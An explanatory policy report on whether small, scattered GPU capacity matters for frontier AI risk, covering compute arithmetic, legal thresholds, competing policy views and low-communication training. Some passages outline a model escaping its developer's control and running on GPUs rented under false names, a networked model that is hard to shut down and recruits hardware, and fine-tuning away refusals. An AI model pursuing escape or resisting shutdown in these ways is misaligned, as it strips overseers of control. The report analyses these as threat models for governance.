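# Whether small, scattered GPU capacity matters for frontier AI risk

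## GPUs, clusters and the market for small lots of computing power

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed it to draw images on screens, which requires repeating the same arithmetic for millions of pixels. It also suits artificial intelligence, because a modern AI model spends nearly all its running time multiplying large tables of numbers. The companies behind the most capable models (the "frontier" of the field) buy or rent GPUs and similar chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands. They install the chips in clusters, which are groups at one site joined by fast links so that they can work on one job.

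Small cloud companies, brokers, rental marketplaces and private owners hold many other GPUs, in lots of one to a few thousand, with only the ordinary internet connecting one owner's machines to the next. In this report, "fragmented capacity" refers to GPUs held this way. Much AI policy does not regulate it, on the assumption that nobody can use it to produce a dangerous frontier model. Whether that assumption is sound depends largely on arithmetic and on how much data chips have to exchange while they work.

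### Counting operations

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a fractional part). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on using this total in regulation, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing it with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Their example is Nvidia's A100, a GPU that performs 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a week of uninterrupted computation is about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

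For language models a short rule gives the total without reference to the hardware:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass takes four more. INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, has 10 billion parameters and learned from a trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the same figure.

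In many recent models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the rule must count only the parameters used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the training run. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate eighteen times too high.

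GPUs differ widely in speed, so analysts often express computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, amounting to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip.

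No chip keeps up its rated speed in real training, because it spends part of the time waiting for data. A fair figure for a well-run cluster is 40% utilisation, which leaves 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100. Sixteen H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) therefore do 16 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. In the other direction, suppose that a developer wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. Each H100 contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run takes about 29,000 of them. The same arithmetic covers other sizes:

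| H100s at 40% utilisation | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 790 years | 7,900 years |
| 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 290 days | 8 years |
| 3,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| 29,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 10 days | 100 days |

A few thousand GPUs are a borderline case because they can reach 10^25 in about three months but cannot reach 10^26 in any period a developer would accept. Nvidia's newer chips each count as two or more H100s, so the number of chips needed for any given row is falling. The table's figures also depend on the GPUs sharing one job efficiently, which is difficult when capacity is fragmented.

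### How much the chips have to exchange

Pre-training is the first stage of training and usually involves the most traffic between chips. The model learns from a very large body of text or other data in batches, and after each batch all the chips must make the same changes to the parameters before starting the next. Memory limits alone force developers to spread the work across many chips. Under a common training recipe, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, including the records that guide its adjustment, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs almost 11 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model and these records takes at least 134 of them, before any text is processed.

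Engineers divide the work in three ways, often all at once. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The groups then average their proposed changes to the model, called gradients, so every update involves a transfer about as large as the model. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. The chips have to merge their partial results in every layer, for every batch, so engineers tend to confine this method to GPUs inside one server, where an H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on successive chips. It transfers far less data, because chips send only the intermediate results at each boundary, but each chip has to wait for results from the one before it, and delays leave costly hardware idle. All of this favours short links with very high capacity,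 and therefore a single site.

Epoch AI has calculated how long training would take without such links, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 using plain data parallelism and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits each, the model's 671 billion parameters make 21.5 trillion bits. Each update requires both sending and receiving that amount, which would take about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3's training took some 235,000 updates (14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million), so the whole run would last about 5,000 years. Epoch AI also calculates that if an update may take no more than ten minutes, the largest trainable model has about 600 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's size.

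The 5,000-year figure is for the most naive method. It includes only transmission time and assumes that every participant has enough memory for a complete copy of the model, which no household does. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange data rarely and in compressed form, cuts the traffic by a factor of a hundred or more. A later section covers its effect on model quality.

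Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills. It involves the same kind of traffic as pre-training, but the job is often small enough to run on one server, so no data has to cross a slow connection. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes around 1% of the pre-training compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also cite estimates that such later improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so the effect can be far larger than the amount of compute used would suggest.

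The 1% figure dates from 2024. Developers have since put much more into reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The share at leading companies is probably higher now. But reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across scattered machines than pre-training is. Most of the GPU time goes into producing the attempts, and a machine that produces them only needs to download the current model occasionally and send back text. Epoch AI notes that the machine's copy of the model is often two to five updates out of date.

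Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers or actions from it, needs the least communication between sites. The GPUs that jointly hold one copy of a model exchange data constantly, and a copy of DeepSeek-V3 in its published 8-bit form takes two servers of eight H100s each. Separate copies don't need to communicate with each other, and their inputs and outputs are mostly text. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes, while one participant in Epoch AI's example has to upload 2.7 terabytes for a single update.

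### Who holds the small lots

The most conventional small holder is a cloud company that rents out perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand data-centre GPUs by the hour or month. The GPUs in its building may well have fast links between them, in which case they form a modest cluster and the fragmentation is between companies.

Brokers own little or no hardware and resell unused time on other companies' machines. San Francisco Compute, for example, runs a market where customers can buy a block of GPU time and sell back the part they no longer want. On a peer marketplace such as Vast.ai, anybody with a suitable machine can offer it for rent. The customer's software then runs on a stranger's hardware, which might be a rack in a professional data centre or a computer in somebody's spare room.

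Most GPUs owned by individuals are gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and roughly a sixth of the H100's speed at 16-bit precision. Nvidia also left out the connector that would link it directly to a neighbouring card. One 4090 can run or fine-tune a small model, but 4090s are poorly suited to being combined for a large one.

These types of GPU holder overlap. A small cloud with idle servers may list them on a marketplace or hand them to a broker, so adding up what each channel offers would count some GPUs twice. Nothing technical prevents a customer from renting from several holders at once, such as sixteen GPUs from each of ten firms.

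A few companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, try to combine holdings like these into single training jobs. Epoch AI distinguishes this decentralised training, in which many independent owners cooperate over the internet, from distributed training, in which one giant company spreads a run over several of its own sites linked by dedicated fibre. A training run across two Microsoft campuses is weak evidence about fragmented capacity, because each campus is itself an enormous cluster.

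"Small" here means anything from one GPU to a few thousand. Even a few thousand is little compared with the largest data centres of late 2025, which Epoch AI estimated at about 300,000 H100-equivalents each, and the record has been doubling every seven months. Yet each of these data centres held less than 2% of the world's stock, which was then about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Much of the rest belongs to other very large companies, so the total doesn't measure how much anyone could gather from small owners.

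### The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP, or in some rules a cluster size, above which a legal duty applies. Legislators like training FLOP because it is easy to calculate and developers can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. They accept that some models below any threshold could pose significant risks.

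The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets out other rules that affect small holders. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to identify general-purpose models, whose providers have lighter duties on documentation and copyright. Sixteen H100s would pass that threshold in six months. Somebody who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 10^25 FLOP, sixteen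 H100s would need more than sixteen years to reach that level, so in practice the rule exempts nearly every small fine-tuner.

These provisions became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. Amendments to the Act came into force in July, but none of the eight main changes in the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), changes the threshold.

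California's threshold is ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning adds little to the total and many developers may fine-tune the same model. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

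Few models meet California's threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, used Epoch AI's estimates to count three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between the two thresholds. New York and Illinois have since joined California in enacting frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

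SB 53 remained in force in November 2026, but its future is unsettled. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a Justice Department taskforce is targeting California's. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model. When it passed the act, the legislature had already found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

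### Three meanings of frontier AI risk

People who disagree about scattered GPUs often have different events in mind. One is the creation of a model more capable than any before it. That normally takes very large-scale pre-training, which compute thresholds exist mainly to catch. If the two legal thresholds are a rough guide, the developer needs roughly 2,900 to 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, all exchanging data at every update.

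Another is the spread of a dangerous capability that already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic can turn customers away as long as the model's parameters stay on machines it controls. If another developer published the parameters of an equally skilled model, making it open-weight, anyone with the hardware to run it would have the capability and could try to fine-tune away its refusals. This would require no new large training run, and a server or two might be enough.

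The remaining worry is that many copies of a model could act at once, for instance in a campaign of break-ins or fraud. A person might direct them, or the model might have escaped its developer's control and be acting on its own. An escaped model would need somewhere to run, and GPUs rented under a false name are an obvious place. Running the copies is inference, so slow links between different owners' GPUs hardly matter. If each lot has fast internal links, 2,000 H100s in 125 separate lots of sixteen can hold 125 copies of a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the same number as 2,000 in one hall.

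The wording of SB 53 shows how easily these meanings can be confused. The act covers developers based on the number of operations used in training. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. Most of these incidents would happen when someone ran an existing model on whatever GPUs were available.

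## Four views on whether small clusters matter

Researchers who fear the same catastrophes give opposite advice about small lots of GPUs. Some would leave them alone on principle. Others would forbid anyone to keep as few as seventeen H100s in a building that inspectors don't visit. A third group thinks regulators are wrong to focus on training, because much of the danger arises afterward. A few companies want frontier models to be trained on scattered GPUs, and argue that this would make the world safer. These groups disagree partly because they have different values, and partly because they hold different beliefs about networks, chips and existing models.

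### Watch only the large clusters

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for concentrating on large clusters. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, asked which ingredient of AI a government can control. They argue that chips, which are physical objects, are easier to control than algorithms, data and trained models, which people can copy almost for free. A large cluster is detectable because it draws tens of megawatts and fills a building that is usually easy to find on satellite images. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds them can shut a user out, and quantifiable, since anyone with access can count them. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, because TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML makes.

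The argument also depends on dangerous models needing more than a few chips. Heim and Koessler base this premise on scaling laws, the measured tendency of models to make fewer errors as their training compute rises. More capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on them. A developer can stay under a threshold by using less compute, but the model will normally be weaker and therefore less worrying.

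One objection is that developers need less compute every year to get the same result. Sastry and colleagues accept this but distinguish a fixed level of skill from the frontier. Matching last year's best model gets cheaper every year, but building a better model than any before it gets more expensive, as long as larger training runs keep improving results. A handful of rich companies should therefore reach each new capability first, and governments can regulate those companies. Their lead also gives society time to use the large clusters to prepare defences before the same capability becomes available on hardware that nobody can govern.

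This view also depends on frontier training needing fast connections, since otherwise the chips could be anywhere. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for inspecting the chips used in large training runs, but excluded gaming cards because they lack the high-speed links of data-centre chips. Dividing a run among several data centres would not be enough to escape inspection, because the monitoring would cover the chips wherever they were. In Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil gave physical reasons for doubting that anyone could scatter training more widely. Each connection along a route adds a delay, light in a fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and the ordinary internet is too slow and unreliable for a frontier run.

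Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about scattered training were overstated. By their account, only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even counting all of a company's sites together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud firms already know who rents large amounts of computing power, and could share information to catch a customer who splits a training run among several firms. Anyone who tried to build a secret network of smaller data centres would still need scarce chips, a lot of money, and fibre-optic cables whose construction would be hard to hide.

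These points are strong arguments against a secret rival to Microsoft, but weaker ones against a tenant with accounts at thirty small clouds. The cables would reveal the project only if its training method needed them, and the sharing scheme among cloud firms was only a suggestion.

The remaining premise is that wider monitoring would do more harm than good. Sastry and colleagues put the exclusion of small-scale computing first among five guardrails. They worry that records of computing activity would expose private lives and trade secrets, that permits would slow an industry that grew up without them, and that central control of computing would invite abuse. A rule that covers only large-scale computing avoids most of these problems. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least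 $100 million at cloud prices, so no university lab or start-up would come near that threshold. Shavit objects on moral grounds that enforcing rules on small-scale training would require a state to resort to "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers".

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of models as well, but they don't think such rules can prevent the worst harms. A copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware, so nobody can find every copy. Thieves and hostile states won't obey the rules, and one small deployment can do enormous damage, for example by designing a pathogen whose recipe then spreads. Because a model is so easy to run anywhere, they see a reason to intervene before it exists.

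The view leads to rules that require developers to report large training runs and cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent large clusters, and perhaps to a registry of advanced chips. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds used only as a first filter, and they say most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

Supporters acknowledge the gaps. Sastry and colleagues grant that fine-tuning on a single GPU can strip a published model of its safeguards, that small specialised models may be dangerous, and that nothing fundamental prevents people from training on many linked gaming cards. Shavit describes how the plan would have to change if circumstances did. If a given capability came to need fewer chips, inspectors could apply the rules to smaller quantities of them. If consumer cards became good enough for large runs, governments could search for undeclared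 data centres, regulate the fast switches that join chips together, or fit consumer chips with monitoring hardware. That last option is hard to reconcile with the moral objection to policing personal computers. Erdil had doubts about reinforcement learning, which needs fewer exchanges between chips. Erdil told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand it as well.

### Training can be scattered

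*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed from decentralised training much as Epoch AI does. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples of distributed training. Decentralised training, under its definition, must also have no central body coordinating the work. The paper cites INTELLECT-1 as an example, but adds that no project has yet fully eliminated central coordination. A single server may still combine everyone's updates, or a company may assign work to the machines.

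Transformer's article uses "decentralized" for a single company that trains across its own data centres, which blurs the distinction between such a company and a network of volunteers. The distinction matters because a government can summon OpenAI but may find nobody in a volunteer network to call on.

Both kinds of training rely on low-communication methods. If these methods work at frontier scale, a training run no longer has to take place at one site, and one of the premises for monitoring only large clusters no longer holds.

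The most direct consequence for small clouds is compute structuring. Suppose the law requires providers to check the identity of any customer who rents enough GPUs for a frontier run. A developer who wants to avoid the check could rent a smaller amount from each of ten providers, put a copy of the model at each, and have the copies exchange updates occasionally. To each provider, the developer would look like an ordinary customer. Under the definitions above, this is distributed training because one organisation directs it, but it uses fragmented capacity. A legal threshold on total training FLOP would still apply to the developer, but the regulator would need another way to learn of the run.

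Kryś and colleagues think that providers might spot the pattern from data volumes and internet addresses if they shared their records, but that a careful developer could obscure it. The machines training INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and could have done so less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none of them has established an independent technical way to verify those figures.

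Kryś and colleagues also expect scattered training to spread capabilities. Outsiders can run powerful models on their own hardware today mainly because some companies publish the weights, which are the model's parameters. If those companies stopped, people could still get such models if they were able to pool their GPUs and train them. The paper's other worry is that these models could be harder to shut down. In the authors' view, authorities keep some control over a model even after its weights are published, because running it at scale takes specialised chips that mostly sit in large clusters, where they can intervene. A peer-to-peer network that trained and ran its own model might leave them nowhere to do so.

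Kryś and colleagues think computing power still matters, because spreading out a run doesn't reduce the computation it needs. They also expect the largest companies to stay ahead, since those companies can quickly adopt any useful trick from a community project. They therefore see a use for export controls on chips. To catch compute structuring, they recommend combining identity checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into chips.

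*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, under which nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They believe that developers are on course to build AI far beyond human ability before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that human extinction is a plausible result.

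One such lot of sixteen chips, at 40% utilisation, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it is hardly a threat by itself. A low limit mainly makes it harder to assemble a banned run from many unregistered lots. That may not be enough, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), from the same institute, proposes adding limits on memory, tracking of individual chips and programmes for whistleblowers.

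Scher and colleagues set the line low partly because nobody can tell in advance how much training makes a model dangerous. They also expect any safe line to fall over time, citing an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability drops threefold each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years, and would eventually fit on an ordinary computer. Like Shavit, they reject monitoring personal machines as morally undesirable, and they doubt that it would work. They conclude that governments must also restrict research into better algorithms to keep the line from falling that far.

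The plan depends on governments acting before anyone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm. After that, they would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues accept would take more invasive measures. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Mythos suggests that time may be running out for a treaty that covers only training.

Dean Ball drew the opposite lesson from the same technical trend in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay from late 2024. Ball argues that even without scattered training, a fixed threshold gradually catches start-ups as well as giants because computing gets cheaper. If legislators raise the threshold to spare the start-ups, they miss small models that by then match earlier large ones. Scattered training also makes it possible to evade a rule that requires data centres to identify every customer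 above a certain amount of compute, by keeping each piece of the job below that amount.

Ball did not claim that this was certain to work, since nobody knew whether a run could span data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip. But large companies short of electricity, universities with a few hundred GPUs each, and Chinese developers under export controls would all benefit, and Ball thought it a safe bet that these incentives would lead to progress.

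On this view, thresholds are a reasonable way to identify what the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years, but they are a poor basis for lasting law. Ball wants policymakers to start by assuming that they do not control AI. Pretending otherwise could drive development underground, much as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. Ball wants them to build institutions that can keep order in a world with AI, and to learn to use AI themselves.

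Ball and the treaty could start from the same bandwidth measurements and still recommend opposite policies, because they differ on how bad the worst outcome is and on whether a government that tries to enforce a strict rule will end up with more control or less.

### Existing models may be enough

A model's abilities can keep growing after training. People who emphasise this think a regulator who watches only training runs will miss much of the risk, whereas both sides of the argument about scattered training assume that the danger comes with a new model.

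Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, worked out what would follow if developers put most of their additional computing power into inference instead of pre-training. A model that reasons for longer about a question, or makes many attempts and picks the best, often gives better answers. Ord offers a rule of thumb that counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

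A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is below the European and Californian thresholds. With 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude, it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which is above both thresholds. The rule is crude. Extra inference helps most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and Ord notes that many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference, though developers were quickly finding ways past that limit.

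A threshold on training compute is meant to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. If the danger depends on how much inference compute a model is given, governments would have to regulate uses instead, which is much harder. Ord considers fixing this by covering models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers trained them to benefit from long inference. But this would give up some of the simplicity that made thresholds attractive. Inference is also easy to split across locations, so a government would learn less about who has frontier capabilities from a list of the largest data centres.

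*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a sequel to the paper on hardware, adds two more routes. One is scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and memory and letting it act in repeated steps. The other is compression, which lets capable models run on consumer hardware. Ansari still finds thresholds useful for identifying models at the training stage, but they don't cover what happens afterwards. The EU's threshold, a revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary code all leave out inference.

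Ansari also reviews writers who reached similar conclusions. Hooker denies that risk rises steadily with training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to obtain a frontier-level model while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or use more compute on inference than is usually optimal. Alexander argues that highly capable open-weight models have made controls on computing power partly obsolete, because people can run these models without going through a few large cloud companies.

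Open weights are the most direct link between this view and fragmented capacity, because people can alter a published model, add scaffolding and run it without a large cluster. Both Shavit and Sastry et al. concede nearly all of this and propose acting before training, but that has no effect on a model whose weights are already public.

Ord's analysis, however, weakens part of the worry. If a model performs well only with a great deal of inference, whoever downloads it has to pay for that inference. This makes open-weight models less useful and less dangerous if misused, and it makes stolen weights less valuable. A given stock of chips can also do less work. If every task takes a hundred times the usual inference, the 125 copies of DeepSeek-V3 that fit on 2,000 scattered H100s together do about as much work as one copy would with the usual amount.

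Open weights are therefore most dangerous when the model already has the necessary skill, while long inference matters most when it doesn't. Someone with a modest number of GPUs can still run an open-weight model at length on a few valuable tasks, such as finding one serious software flaw. Doing the same for thousands of targets at once would be much harder.

Ord also describes a future in which developers use long inference during training. A model that thinks at length can write high-quality examples for the next model to learn from, which could restart the growth of pre-training. Very large clusters would then become more important again, and there would be more reason to monitor them.

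Ansari wants governments to regulate inference as well as training, and assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Fifteen of them build on technology that commercial providers already have in production. But Ansari rated them on evidence from four vendors, and treats models that people run on their own hardware as a gap in coverage. Fine-tuning also defeats any safeguard inside the model. The proposals would have the most effect at large providers and the least on small private machines, where open-weight models are hardest to control.

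### Collective training as a safeguard

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that combining scattered GPUs, which others fear, would make frontier AI safer. Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, one of the companies trying to do this. In what Long calls Protocol Learning, participants contribute computing power to a common model and receive part ownership of it in return.

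Long argues that training has become so expensive that soon only a few corporations and states will be able to afford the best models. Open-weight releases can't correct this for long, in Long's view, because no company will keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. A lasting alternative would therefore have to pay its contributors. Long believes that payment could attract more hardware than any single company owns, and cites Bitcoin mining, which drew about 70 times as much power as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to buy.

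Long's technical premise is that the necessary techniques already exist separately. Researchers have trained models over slow connections, divided models too large for one machine, kept training as computers joined and left, mixed fast and slow hardware, and guarded against participants who send false results. No system had combined all five abilities when Long wrote, but Long regards the obstacles as engineering problems. In an earlier essay, *Decentralized Training Looms*, Long (2024) addresses the objection that scattered training will always cost more. Long replies that price matters little if the pooled hardware produces the best model, because so many people will use it that the extra cost per use will be small.

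A share in the model is worth something only if people have to use it through the network. If one participant could copy the finished weights and run them more cheaply in a data centre, nobody would have a reason to join. The model therefore has to be unextractable, which Long defines as meaning that no group of participants can obtain a usable copy with less computing power than it would take to train the model from scratch. Each machine holds only part of the model, and the machines work together to produce answers. *Protocol Learning* leaves the technical design to later work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes one attempt to let people train and run a model together without the full weights existing in one place at any point.

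Granted all this, Long expects several risks to fall:

- No single company would decide what a widely used model teaches people.
- Companies would have less reason to race and neglect safety, since they could get a larger model by cooperating.
- Small countries could help to shape a model instead of importing one.
- The training data and methods would be public, so users could look for behaviour that somebody had planted.
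- Nobody could take the weights away and fine-tune them for harmful purposes, because any change would need the agreement of many participants.

Long also names the main drawback, the no-off problem. A few people at a company can decide to cut the power to its servers, but a network keeps its model running as long as enough machines stay connected to hold all the pieces. To stop it, the participants would all have to withdraw within a short time, and newcomers would have to refuse to replace them. Withdrawing would mean giving up income, and the more capable the model, the more income they would lose. Long also considers a model that becomes good at influencing people and recruits more hardware for itself.

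Outsiders might be able to stop a training run in an emergency by sending it bad updates. In one possible design, contributors put down a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds that they sent false work. An outsider with enough money could accept the losses and keep sending bad updates until the run failed. Better checks would keep out ordinary saboteurs but would also block this method, and Long says that physical measures, such as disrupting communications, might then be the only option left. In any case, bad updates can't affect a model once its training is finished.

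A collective model is clearly harder to stop than one that runs only on one company's servers. It may be easier to stop than an open-weight model, because anyone can run an open-weight model in private indefinitely, while the collective model exists only inside a network that has rules. But if somebody extracts the weights, the network has produced another open-weight model. Long's conclusion that overall risk would fall therefore depends on the network preventing extraction, which nobody has shown it can do at frontier scale.

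Some of the plan's supporters may not want the safeguards either. Long's earlier essay lists useful early products of a small network, including add-ons that alter the safety settings chosen by a model's designers.

More recent work shares the ambition. *Covenant-72B* (2026), a report on a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, calls open participation the key to democratising the development of such models. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, presents decentralised networks as a third competitor alongside the United States and China. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes decentralised training as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes compute governance powerful. The paper welcomes this, while Kryś and colleagues warn about almost exactly the same thing. They also see possible benefits, such as a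 check on concentrated power and access to private data that its owners would never hand to a large company, and they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. Someone who dislikes the prospect can still agree with Ball that governments should prepare for AI they do not control.

### The questions that divide them

Seven factual questions separate these positions, and a firm answer to any of them should move somebody.

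| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can training over ordinary internet connections match a large cluster? | Watching only large clusters is no longer enough | Strict limits on small clusters lose much of their purpose, and collective training cannot compete |
| Can anyone gather enough scattered GPUs for a frontier run? | Compute structuring and collective training become practical | The dozen or so largest owners remain the ones to watch |
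| Does a dangerous model still need 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP of training? | Present thresholds catch the right developers | The line has to fall, or governments have to rely on something else |
| Can a few GPUs make a published model dangerous? | Controls on training come too late for open-weight models | Supporters of large-cluster monitoring can safely ignore small fine-tuners |
| Can scattered copies of a model do serious harm together? | Small lots matter even if nobody can train on them | The case for rules on inference rests on large providers |
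| Can authorities monitor small lots at an acceptable cost? | The main objection to a low registration limit weakens | The case for adapting to AI instead of controlling it grows stronger |
| Can a network stop its members from extracting a model? | Collective training could prevent private misuse, but the no-off problem remains | Collective training produces ordinary open-weight models |

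## How training works over slow connections, and what it loses

Whether scattered chips can match a large cluster depends first on how rarely they can exchange data without degrading the model. Ordinary training exchanges data after every batch, and a home connection is far too slow for that. Most attempts to get around this build on a Google DeepMind method described in *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). Later versions have cut the traffic enough that a few well-equipped sites can train together over modest connections. Training on thousands of small machines involves other losses that better compression doesn't remove.

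### Training alone and averaging later

DiLoCo gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica. The chips within a group have fast links to each other, but the groups may be on different continents. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All M replicas start from the same parameters, θ_old.
2. Each replica trains on its own share of the data for H steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule that converts gradients into changes to the parameters). Replica m finishes with parameters θ_m.
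3. Each replica subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones and sends the difference.
4. An outer optimiser averages the differences and uses the result to update the shared model. Every replica receives the new parameters and starts the next round from them.

In symbols:

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The simplest outer optimiser subtracts Δ from θ_old, which makes the new model the plain average of the replicas. If one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and four replicas finish with 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the differences are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. Their average, Δ, is 0.07, so the parameter's new value is 0.93.

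Plain averaging performed poorly in the 2023 experiments. DiLoCo therefore uses an outer optimiser with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of the movement in earlier rounds and continues partly in that direction:

v_new = μ v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η (Δ + μ v_new)

Here μ sets how much of the earlier movement carries over, and η sets the size of the step.

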